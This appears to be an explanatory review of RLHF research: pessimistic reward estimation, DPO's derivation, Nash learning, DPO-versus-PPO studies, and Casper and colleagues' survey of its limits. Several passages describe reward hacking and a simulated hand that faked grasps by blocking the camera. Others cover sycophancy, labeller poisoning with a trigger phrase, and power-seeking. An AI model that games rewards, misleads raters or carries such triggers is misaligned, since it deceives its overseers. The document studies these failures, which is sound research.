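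A policy trained on the fitted reward can go wrong in exactly those places. Zhu and colleagues proved this with an example of four answers, in which only two features matter. The true weights are −1 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second:

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

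Labellers compare A with B many times but compare B with C only once. C is better by 1.0, so the Bradley–Terry model gives a 27% chance that the labeller picks B. If that happens, the best-fitting weight on the first feature is positive, A or B gets the highest score, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring option loses at least 1.0 compared with D. Another million comparisons of A with B would not help, because A and B have the same first feature. Zhu and colleagues proved that the average loss stays above 0.1 however large the dataset grows.

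Their remedy is a pessimistic estimate. The algorithm keeps every set of weights that is statistically compatible with the comparisons, rather than only the best one. It scores each policy under all of these sets and picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. A and B depend on the first weight, for which there is only one comparison, so their lowest plausible scores are very low. D was never compared with anything, but it depends only on the second weight, which can be estimated precisely from the many comparisons of A with B. Its lowest plausible score is therefore close to 0.1, and the algorithm chooses it.

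This requires good coverage, meaning that the comparisons contain enough information about the features of the best policy's answers. The guarantee limits the loss to the error bound above multiplied by a number that grows as coverage gets worse. In the example this number is close to 1. If the dataset contains no information about the best answers, the number has no limit and the guarantee is worthless. Zhu and colleagues proved that, for a given level of coverage, no other method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

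The result explains over-optimisation mathematically, and Zhu and colleagues connected it to the curves Gao and colleagues had measured. It also gives the KL penalty a theoretical justification, although the penalty is only a rough substitute for a pessimistic estimate because it depends on how far the policy has moved from the starting model, not on how many comparisons support a particular score. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network, and pointed to approximations from other work.

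They also examined InstructGPT's method of splitting each ranking into pairs. This leads to the right weights too, but with plenty of data it is less efficient than fitting the probability of the whole ranking.

### When preferences can replace rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin, all at Princeton, showed in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) that under certain conditions, learning from preferences is hardly harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a number for what it does. It might have been harder because a comparison contains less information than a score, since anyone who knows the scores can work out the comparison. The three built an interface that turns people's comparisons into rewards that any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can use.

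The interface keeps a list of plausible reward functions. When the algorithm needs the reward for a new behaviour, the interface checks whether these functions give roughly the same estimate of how much better that behaviour is than a fixed reference behaviour. If they do, it returns that estimate without asking anyone. If the estimates differ, it has people compare the behaviour with the reference many times and converts the share of wins into a score. It then removes the reward functions that don't fit the result.

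The algorithm needs no more practice than it would with real rewards. The number of human comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function is and how accurate the rewards have to be, and it doesn't grow with the amount of practice. The interface therefore needs far fewer comparisons than asking people about every attempt would.

For this to work, the true reward has to belong to a known family of functions, and the algorithm has to tolerate small errors in the rewards. Wang and colleagues also had to assume that the curve turning a difference in scores into a probability of preference is known and never too flat. They proved that the best policy can be impossible to identify without these last two conditions.

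Unanimous comparisons show the order of outcomes but not how far apart they are. Suppose there are three outcomes, and everyone always prefers the best to the middle one and the middle one to the worst. One policy always produces the middle outcome, while another produces the best half the time and the worst half the time. Scores of 0.5, 0 and −1 for the best, middle and worst outcomes fit the comparisons perfectly and favour the first policy, since the second averages −0.25. Scores of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit just as well but favour the second policy, which then averages +0.25.

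Some disagreement among people helps, but only if we know the curve. In the other example, people prefer the best outcome to the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one to the worst 80% of the time, and the best to the worst 90.3% of the time. Both the Bradley–Terry curve and a curve with a different shape fit these figures. The Bradley–Terry scores favour getting the middle outcome for certain over a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst, while the other curve's scores favour the gamble. (The printed proof has the two chances the wrong way round.) So the formula in InstructGPT's reward model can determine whether a chatbot should be reliably decent or sometimes brilliant and sometimes awful, and no number of comparisons among these outcomes could show that the formula was the wrong one.

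The bound on the number of comparisons can also be impractically large. It has the square of the Bradley–Terry curve's smallest slope in its denominator, and the curve gets very flat when scores are far apart. If scores can differ by 10, the slope at that difference is about 5,500 times smaller than at zero, which raises the bound by a factor of about 30 million. Wang and colleagues suspected that a finer analysis would remove much of this factor.

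The reduction also requires a reward function that fits people's preferences. For cases where none exists, Wang and colleagues looked for a von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy. It may have to choose at random among several behaviours. Finding such a policy means training two copies of the agent against each other, which is a game and not ordinary reinforcement learning. If people judge only the final result, such as how a kitchen looks after a robot has cleaned it, each copy can run an existing algorithm on its own. Wang and colleagues left open whether the problem ever reduces to training a single agent.

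### DPO: the same objective without reinforcement learning

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford kept the laboratories' objective and assumptions but simplified the training. Their method, DPO, follows from a few lines of algebra.

For a single prompt x, InstructGPT's objective is to find the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))]

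where the sum runs over all possible answers y and π₀ is the starting model. Since r is the same as β log e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / (π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the inner brackets, except that the expression doesn't add up to one over all answers. Dividing it by its total, Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β), turns it into a proper set of probabilities:

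π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π*. Ziegler and colleagues had noted this exact solution in 2019.

It is hard to use directly because of Z(x). A model that chooses among 50,000 tokens can write about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

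r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. Both scores contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log[π*(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log[π*(B|x) / π₀(B|x)]

The last step is to put this difference into the loss that InstructGPT used for its reward model, with the policy in training, π, in place of π*. If the labeller preferred A, then

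loss = −log σ(β log[π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)])

Everything in this formula is easy to compute, since a language model can compute the probability of any given answer. Training lowers the loss over a fixed set of comparisons, much as in ordinary fine-tuning. The policy doesn't have to generate any answers during training.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, A, by 0.5 and lowered that of the other answer, B, by 0.5. The implied rewards are 0.05 and −0.05, which differ by 0.1. Because σ(0.1) is about 0.525, the policy now predicts a 52.5% chance that a person prefers A. The loss is −log 0.525, or about 0.644, compared with 0.693 before training. For the policy to predict 73%, the log-probability ratios would have to differ by 10, which means A would have to become about 22,000 times more probable relative to B than it was at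 the start. Over 100 tokens, that is a relative change of about 10% per token.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that this rewriting loses nothing in principle. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither people's predicted choices nor the best policy, and apart from such additions, every reward function has a policy that represents it. DPO therefore still has a reward, built into the policy. It removes the reinforcement learning but still relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a stable score exists.

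Their experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the cleanest test, GPT-2 learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. At every distance from the starting model, DPO got more reward than PPO, even when PPO could use the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the human-written reference about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons and PPO's in 26%.

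The evidence on dialogue was weaker. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get it to beat a model without that training. So as a stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better. This shows that DPO was useful, but it does not compare DPO with well-tuned PPO.

### What to optimise when preferences run in a cycle

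Reward models and DPO both fail to represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether individuals have cyclic preferences. A group can have them even if each member is consistent, and a reward model trained on everybody's choices has to represent the group's preferences. As Kaufmann and colleagues observe, most theoretical work assumes there are no cycles because this simplifies the derivations.

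Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the reward model with a preference model. It reads two answers side by side and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The training goal is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

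Both sides of this contest can use the same policy, and at the solution neither gains by switching to another. This solution is a Nash equilibrium, the same as the von Neumann winner that Wang and colleagues had looked for six months earlier. Social choice theorists have studied it since the 1960s as maximal lotteries. One author was at ENSAE, a French school of statistics and economics, and the rest worked at Google DeepMind.

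Their example has three answers and three types of people. Type 1 always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, type 2 prefers 1 to 3, and type 3 prefers 3 to 2. Each type chooses at random when shown either of the other two pairs. If the types are equally common, each of these preferences holds in two thirds of comparisons across the population, and together they form a cycle. The best a reward model can do is give all three answers the same score and predict an even split for every pair. The Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time, and no other policy's answers are preferred to its answers more than half the time.

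Now suppose that type 1 is slightly less common, at 30.3% of people, with 34.8% in each of the other groups. The resulting policies are very different:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash policy | 34.8% | 34.8% | 30.3% |

The reward-maximising policy always gives answer 1, although 65% of people prefer answer 2. If type 1 became slightly more common than the others, that policy would switch entirely to answer 2, while the Nash policy would hardly change. Munos and colleagues believe the Nash policy's mixture of answers better reflects the diversity of people's preferences.

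The contrast is less extreme in practice because the KL penalty discourages such jumps. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the scores are about 0.03, −0.03 and 0. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02 and a starting model that gives each answer equally often, the best policy gives answer 1 about 79% of the time and answer 2 about 4%. That is still a large effect for such a small difference in the population. The mathematics of equilibria does not show whether people are better served by a random answer.

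To find the equilibrium, Munos and colleagues trained the policy against a blend of itself and the starting model, making answers that beat the blend more probable. They added a KL penalty of size τ and proved that after T steps the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8 / [τ²(T + 1)]. The proof assumes a known preference model and a policy that stores a separate probability for every answer, which no language model does. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proved convergence for a more realistic kind of policy. It also found that simple self-play may be unstable, and added a stabilising step before applying the method to language models.

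In the original experiment, Google's PaLM 2 model compared summaries of Reddit posts and chose those from the best Nash variant over those from a model trained by ordinary RLHF about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues said this demonstration was not meant to show that either approach was superior, because one used a preference model and the other a reward model, and the two may have differed in quality. There is a good argument that the stable score only approximates the preferences of groups of people, but it is much less clear from this evidence how much quality chatbots lose as a result.

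### DPO against PPO in 2024

For a while the evidence on DPO and PPO conflicted. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) noted that the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO, while DPO was often ahead on academic benchmarks. They cited the French company Mistral for DPO's strong results. They were from Tsinghua University, the company OpenPsi and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

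They began with a case in which DPO can go wrong even if the training works perfectly. Of three possible answers, the starting model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. The dataset has one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of those two answers, and it reaches its minimum whenever the second answer's probability falls to zero. A policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss. PPO could not reach this policy, because the KL penalty on an answer that the starting model never gives is infinite.

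This is an extreme case, but ordinary training can have the same problem. DPO's loss depends on the gap between two log-probability ratios, so it also falls when both answers become less probable, provided the rejected one loses more. The lost probability must move to other answers, possibly ones that nobody has compared. Zhu and colleagues had found the same weakness in reward models. With PPO, the model at least generates such answers during training and is penalized for them.

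Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on real tasks. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better in 42% of cases, DPO's better in 30%, and the rest as ties. On a safety dataset, DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time, against 99.5% for PPO. DPO's rate rose to 95.8% after they fine-tuned the model further on safe answers and removed pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe, but its answers were much less helpful than PPO's.

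The largest gap was on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of them, up from 15.2% before that training. The DPO version solved none and wrote a lot of meaningless code. PPO's reward came from running the programs on test cases, so the result concerns the training algorithm and has little to do with learning from human feedback.

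PPO's success also depended on its settings. On introductory problems from another programming benchmark, the starting model solved 38.6%, and training it with an ordinary version of PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Rescaling the training signal, using much larger batches and letting the reference model gradually follow the policy raised the score to 44.4%. Weak PPO baselines could therefore explain some of DPO's better results in early comparisons, including those in the paper that introduced DPO.

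*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of these comparisons. The team came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and the University of Washington, and included Nathan Lambert, one of the speakers at the ICML tutorial. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with both DPO and PPO on five datasets and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks. The model's average before this training was 56.8.

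| Preference data | Source of the preferences | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Collected from the web | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Volunteers | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | Paid crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Synthetic | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Changing the data made a bigger difference. Moving from Anthropic's dialogues to UltraFeedback, which has separate ratings for different aspects of each answer, raised scores by 3.2 points with DPO and 4.3 with PPO. When Ivison and colleagues increased the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters, the score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 53 to 58, but the overall average rose by only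 0.6.

Both models learned from the same preferences, a comparison that InstructGPT's evaluation had lacked. The result suggests that the choice of algorithm has a real but small effect, at least for general-purpose assistants of this size. Ivison and colleagues also preferred the name "learning from preference feedback" to RLHF, because the method does not always involve humans or reinforcement learning.

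### Why a model's own answers help

A performance gap between PPO and DPO is hard to explain because the methods differ in several ways. PPO uses a separate reward model, a different loss, and answers that the policy generates during training. Researchers call training on such answers on-policy or online, and training on a fixed dataset offline. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated the difference between online and offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). Several of them had also worked on Nash learning.

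They used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-probability ratios towards a fixed target so that it doesn't keep growing. The offline version trained on pairs from a dataset. The online version used the same loss, but the policy generated new pairs during training and a preference model chose the better response in each. On all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, the online version reached higher peak performance and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Both versions got worse again after too much training, so doing without a separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation.

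The result is surprising because the online version received no new information from people. The preference model had learned from the same comparisons that the offline version used. In a game such as Go, by contrast, an agent that keeps playing learns new facts from real wins and losses.

Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the wider variety of online answers nor the poor quality of some answers in the dataset convincingly accounted for it, and it remained with larger policies and with a different kind of loss. Offline policies were better than online ones at telling which of two answers people preferred, yet they wrote worse answers. One remedy that worked was to build the offline dataset from answers similar to those of the starting model, which imitates the first stage of online training.

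This also suggests why a reward model may be worth having. If judging is easier than writing, as the laboratories assumed, a set of comparisons may be enough to teach a network to recognise good answers but not enough to teach it to write them. In on-policy training, the policy writes its own answers and the reward model scores each one. The policy can then correct its own mistakes instead of learning from a fixed dataset that may be full of mistakes it would never make.

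*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), by researchers at three American universities and Google DeepMind, offers a related explanation. It uses the term "mode-seeking" both for methods that sample from the current policy and for methods that push down the probability of bad answers. Such methods concentrate probability on some of the good answers, while imitation spreads it over everything in the data. On this account, DPO has only one of the two advantages, because it pushes down rejected answers but does not sample from the current policy.

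Theorists were still working on the gap in 2025 and 2026. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) examined the value of reinforcement learning in fine-tuning, and *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) treated RLHF and DPO as a dichotomy. *Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it* appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. An estimator is misspecified if the truth lies outside the set of possibilities it can fit.

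This could apply to DPO. The proof that DPO and RLHF have the same solution assumes that the policy can give any probability to any answer. A real network has a limited number of weights, and changing the probability of one answer changes those of many others. If the network cannot represent the ideal policy, each method can only approximate it. Reinforcement learning seeks the highest penalised reward the network can achieve, while DPO seeks the best fit to the recorded comparisons. DPO's approximation therefore depends on which pairs are in the dataset.

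The laboratories' fifth assumption is therefore only partly true. Reinforcement learning is not necessary for learning from comparisons, and DPO often comes close to PPO without the slow step of generating and scoring answers during training. That made it attractive to universities and to companies such as Mistral. But in the controlled studies of 2024, training on the model's own answers consistently gave better results, sometimes by a wide margin. PPO, online IPO and repeated DPO all do this. In repeated DPO, the model writes new pairs after each round and a reward model, which DPO was designed to avoid, labels them. In the safety experiment by Xu and colleagues, repeated DPO reached 99.9% safe answers but remained less helpful than PPO.

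## The 32-author critique of July 2023

The theorists mostly took people's comparisons as given and asked how best to train on them. In July 2023, Casper, Davies and 30 colleagues published a survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which they also asked who makes the comparisons, what those people can see, and what a model learns from their mistakes. They listed 23 problems and argued that no improvement to RLHF would fully solve ten of them.

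Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, and Xander Davies of Harvard organised the project and did the central writing. Eight authors were at MIT, four each at Berkeley and Cambridge, and three each at Harvard and ETH Zurich. Seven more were at other universities. One worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, one at the French organisation EffiSciences, and one independently. Dorsa Sadigh, an adviser on the paper, also spoke at that month's workshop on preferences. Claudia Shi, then at Columbia, has since joined Meta's research laboratory FAIR, according to Shi's website.

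They wrote the survey because many of the flaws were "known to research and product teams", but hardly anyone had set them out systematically in public, and a newcomer had no single place to find them all. The companies had disclosed some of these flaws, and some of the survey's best evidence comes from their own researchers. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had measured how many errors people miss when they check a model's summaries. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had documented sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear. OpenAI had reported that RLHF made GPT-4's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers were right.

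In a September 2023 summary with the same title, Casper (2023) wrote that the critique had reviewed more than 250 papers. Casper also wrote that the companies' internal safety evaluations had missed many failures of deployed chatbots. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that product teams already knew about the problems, unless the two statements concern different failures. OpenAI did know that ChatGPT could invent facts, because it had warned about this when it announced the chatbot.

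### Thirteen tractable problems and ten fundamental ones

Casper and colleagues called a problem tractable if better methods could reasonably deal with it within RLHF. They called it fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Developers can still reduce a fundamental problem, but they have to avoid what remains by using something else or make up for it with other safeguards. (The printed text twice states that RLHF "could" fully address these problems, an obvious slip for "could not".)

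| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Finding representative labellers who give good feedback; labellers' harmful opinions; deliberate poisoning of the data; careless mistakes; labellers who cannot see everything relevant; biased choice of examples | Tasks too hard for people to judge; people who can be misled; cost against quality; detailed feedback against efficient feedback |
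| Reward model | Difficulty and expense of testing it | One person's values do not fit a reward function; one function cannot represent a diverse society; wrong generalisation from correct labels; reward hacking |
| Policy | Unstable reinforcement learning; attacks by users; biases from the starting model; loss of variety | Failure in new conditions despite correct rewards; power-seeking by optimal agents |
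| Joint training | Shifts in the data as the policy changes; deciding when to collect fresh labels | None |

The survey lists six tractable and four fundamental problems with the feedback stage, one tractable and four fundamental problems with the reward model, four tractable and two fundamental problems with the policy, and two tractable problems and no fundamental ones with joint training. It doesn't rank these 23 problems by frequency or harm.

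### The people who judge

The critique's evidence on labellers comes from the companies' own papers. OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT labellers drew 19 replies. Roughly half of the respondents were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and a similar share were aged 25 to 34. Anthropic hired a group that was 68% white from an initial pool that was 82% white, though its labellers were closer to the general population in other respects, such as sex.

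Other researchers had found that ChatGPT's models became more politically biased after RLHF. Casper and colleagues pointed to OpenAI's practice of choosing labellers who agreed with its researchers, but conceded that the exact cause was unclear. They classed the problem as tractable because a company can choose and train its labellers better.

A labeller could also attack the model on purpose. Anthropic's crowdworkers could discuss anything with its chatbot. One of them could have repeatedly typed a particular phrase and chosen the harmful answer each time, to make the finished model behave badly whenever a user typed that phrase. Nobody knew how practical this was, but a similar attack had worked with very few examples on models trained on written instructions and answers.

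Labellers sometimes lack information. In one robotics experiment, people watched flat images of a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. This kind of problem counts as tractable because giving labellers more complete information can solve it.

Extra information helps less when the task is hard. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, people with unlimited time to find errors in a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical ones. Other researchers found that programmers overlooked security holes that an AI assistant had introduced into their code. Casper and colleagues called this problem fundamental because human intelligence is limited, and expected it to get worse as models become more capable than the people judging them.

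People can also be misled. A reward model learns what people approve of, so training reinforces anything that raises approval, including the authoritative tone that Mu had warned students about. This can happen even when the labeller is careful and the model has no intent to deceive. In 2023 this was mostly an argument about incentives, with sycophancy as the best-documented example. Researchers later tested it directly on people.

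### Why comparisons can favour the worse option

The fourth fundamental problem with feedback is that its cheapest form doesn't record how much better one answer is than another. The survey illustrates this with two kinds of action, A and B. A labeller always recognises that A is worth 1, but recognises that B is worth 10 in only 40% of cases. In the other 60%, the labeller overlooks B's merits and concludes that it is worth nothing.

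If the labeller gives ratings, A averages 1 and B averages

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

If the labeller only picks the better of the two, A wins 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if B were worth 1,000, because a comparison records only which one won. More comparisons would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

Optimisation magnifies this small gap. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the best policy raises the odds of A against B by a factor of e^(0.41/0.02), or more than 600 million. The average of 4 is also right only if the labeller's zeros are correct. If B is really worth 10 every time, the mistake is even worse.

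Casper and colleagues concluded that comparisons lead to policies with a high median value rather than a high average. This is exactly true when one option always has the same value, but not for every pair of options. Ratings don't easily solve the problem, because they take more effort, people use the scale differently, and the order in which answers appear affects them. Wilde and colleagues had tried a compromise, a slider that lets people show how strongly they prefer one option, but it requires a more complicated model of how people respond.

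The example doesn't fully fit its label. Ratings and slider scores are still human feedback, and a company can train a reward model on them, so changing the form of the feedback does not mean leaving RLHF. Helping the labeller notice B's merits would also work, and the survey classes missing information as tractable. Richer feedback does cost more, but that is a less alarming problem.

### Whose score the reward model learns

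The usual mathematics of RLHF describes a labeller's feedback y as

y = f(H, x, ε)

where H is a single human, x is the set of answers shown and ε is random noise. If two labellers choose differently between the same answers, only ε can account for it. Treating disagreement as noise is therefore built into the formula. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues proposed

y = f(v(π, x), Hⱼ, c)

Here Hⱼ is one person drawn from a varied population, c is the context in which that person judges, and v(π, x) is what the person sees of the model π and its answers. The formula allows for two people disagreeing because they want different things, and for one person choosing differently on different days. It has terms for what the usual formula leaves out but doesn't provide a way to estimate them.

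As evidence of disagreement they cited agreement rates of 63% to 77% from the three best-known OpenAI and Anthropic papers. These figures mix agreement between labellers with agreement between labellers and researchers, and they can't show why people disagreed. Suppose two labellers agree 73% of the time, about the rate for InstructGPT. Perhaps they want the same things but each makes a mistake 16% of the time. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

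0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73

Or perhaps nobody makes mistakes, but the population is evenly divided on 54% of the pairs:

0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73

Averaging more labels gets closer to what everyone wants in the first case, but hides a division between people in the second. Showing people the same pair twice would help tell the cases apart, because error-prone labellers would contradict themselves about 27% of the time and labellers in the second case never would. The survey cites better evidence from an earlier robotics study by Bıyık and Sadigh, which found distinct clusters in people's feedback.

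Casper and colleagues recommended work toward training a separate reward model for each group, but they also cited a 2016 proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify a mixture of score functions without further context. A developer would therefore have to know something about who made each choice. Even with a perfect model of every group, the developer would still have to decide what a chatbot should do when the groups want incompatible things.

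Two more fundamental problems would remain even if everyone agreed. Many reward functions can fit the same comparisons, even with unlimited data, and a reward model may learn one that goes wrong on unfamiliar answers. Zhu and colleagues had shown this for a simple case earlier that year. Strong optimisation against the reward model then exploits its errors. The survey cites proofs that proxies no agent can exploit are very rare in complex environments, and experiments in which more capable agents exploited their rewards more. These results make some reward hacking likely, but they don't show how much a particular chatbot will do.

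Casper and colleagues classed only one problem at this stage as tractable, that of testing the reward model. Developers usually test it by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the result. This relies on human approval, as the training did, so it is likely to miss the same errors. Casper and colleagues suggested "thorough and expensive evaluations", but more of the same evaluations would not reveal an error that people can't see. The problem therefore seems at least partly fundamental by their own criterion.

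### What the policy learns

Reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's answers, an effect called mode collapse. This is sometimes useful. If an assistant is 90% sure that the answer is yes, it should say "probably" every time instead of "yes" 90% of the time and "no" the other 10%. But when a user asks for a hundred imaginary doctors, the doctors should vary, so a model that always returns the highest-scoring one fails. The survey classifies the problem as tractable because developers can train a model to match a desired spread of answers.

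The starting model also causes problems. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to a network trained on web text, which Casper and colleagues called a convenient starting point but not a principled one. If confident passages on the web are more often correct, the reward model may learn to reward confidence itself, which training then reinforces in the policy.

A policy can also fail even if every reward it received was correct. If two things always occur together in training, such as a correct answer and a pleased user, the rewards don't indicate which one the policy should pursue. The difference appears only when one occurs without the other. Better sampling reduces the risk, but no finite set of examples covers every situation users will create.

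Training the reward model and the policy together creates a feedback loop. If the reward model overrates long answers, the policy writes more of them, and they make up more of the next batch that people judge. Answers the reward model underrates gradually disappear, so labellers can no longer correct the mistake. Collecting fresh labels helps, but a company that does it too often wastes information in its existing labels, and if it waits too long, the policy moves to answers on which the reward model is unreliable.

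### The laboratories' five assumptions

The theorists had concentrated on two of the five assumptions behind InstructGPT. The critics covered all of them:

| Assumption | Objection in the survey | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A person's comparisons reveal a stable score | Values depend on context and change over time | Fundamental, but marginal |
| One score function can serve everyone | The majority wins and minorities may lose out | Fundamental |
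| Judging is easier than producing, and labellers judge well enough | People miss errors in hard tasks and can be misled | Fundamental |
| A reward model is accurate enough if a KL penalty limits the policy | Wrong generalisation and reward hacking | Fundamental |
| Reinforcement learning is the way to use the data | Instability and loss of variety | Tractable |

They rejected only half of the third assumption. The survey lists as an advantage of RLHF that people can often recognise good behaviour more easily than they can demonstrate it, but objects that this does not mean they can recognise it well enough. On the fourth assumption, they credited the KL penalty with stopping models from writing nonsense, but did not think it made an imperfect reward safe to optimise.

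The critique was mildest about reinforcement learning. It noted that other methods already got competitive results without it, citing, among others, the DPO paper from that spring. Comparisons of DPO and PPO in 2024 largely supported this point.

### How well the argument holds up

The division into tractable and fundamental problems is the survey's most original part and its weakest. Casper and colleagues called the division soft and described five of the 23 labels as marginal. Their reasons for the labels are not always consistent. They call a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers fundamental because nobody can eliminate them completely, but the same is true of careless mistakes, which they call tractable.

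Some of the problems the survey calls fundamental also fail its own test, because giving up RLHF would not remove them. Carefully collected data costs more than carelessly collected data under any method, and the survey notes that demonstrations often take more effort and expertise than comparisons. The appendix states that one function's inability to represent a diverse society is a limitation of AI alignment in general and not of RLHF.

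The test also depends on what counts as RLHF. The survey's definition requires a reward model, so a company that switched to DPO could say it no longer used RLHF, but it would still face over-optimisation, as Tang and colleagues later found. The labels are more useful as practical judgements about whether better engineering will probably be enough, and most of them are sensible when read that way.

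Casper and colleagues acknowledged that some of the problems they listed are not specific to RLHF. They considered the problems of joint training fairly specific to it, but the difficulties with policies are common to reinforcement learning as a whole. Sycophancy also occurs in models that have had no RLHF. RLHF can amplify it, but Casper and colleagues could not say how much of it RLHF had caused.

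The claim about power-seeking needs the most caution. It rests on theorems by Turner and colleagues, which show roughly that for most possible goals in certain kinds of environment, the optimal policy keeps many options open, because options are useful whatever the goal. A chatbot trained with RLHF is not optimal for any goal, and the KL penalty is designed to keep it from becoming so. InstructGPT's training also treated each answer as a single decision, so there was no later step where extra options would help.

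Turner and Tadepalli had extended the argument in 2022 to some agents that are not optimal, so it cannot be dismissed just for assuming optimality. It applies more naturally to systems that act over many steps. But the survey's two examples are weak. One is a hypothetical chatbot that steers people away from difficult topics, and the other is sycophancy, which is more simply explained by labellers rewarding agreement.

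In the online discussion after the paper's release, one reader asked why openness should matter more for RLHF than for other safety techniques. A reply on the paper's behalf conceded that the main advantages of openness were not specific to RLHF, but argued that the paper's list of details to disclose was. Another reader complained about missing citations. Others welcomed having a single reference, and one said they had mostly seen short, informal explanations of what was wrong with the method. Casper and colleagues published the survey in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, and it was a poster at ICLR in 2025.

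Researchers who had built the method did not claim it was enough. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper and by then no longer at OpenAI, described RLHF in January 2023 as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder alignment problems. Sam Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic had argued in 2022 that human feedback alone could not supervise superhuman systems, and Bowman and Ethan Perez, also at Anthropic, commented on the survey before publication. The disagreement was about relying on a first step in products with hundreds of millions of users. Casper wrote that RLHF's most prominent effect so far had been to advance AI's capabilities, and declined to call this good or bad.

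### What the critics recommended

Casper and colleagues wanted developers to combine RLHF with other safeguards, so that one would catch what another missed. For feedback, they suggested having AI systems help people judge answers, marking particular passages instead of whole answers, and checking each step of a solution. For the reward model, they suggested tracking several goals at once and keeping the policy away from answers whose reward scores are uncertain. They also recommended attacking models before release to find their weaknesses, having outsiders audit them, and studying how networks work internally.

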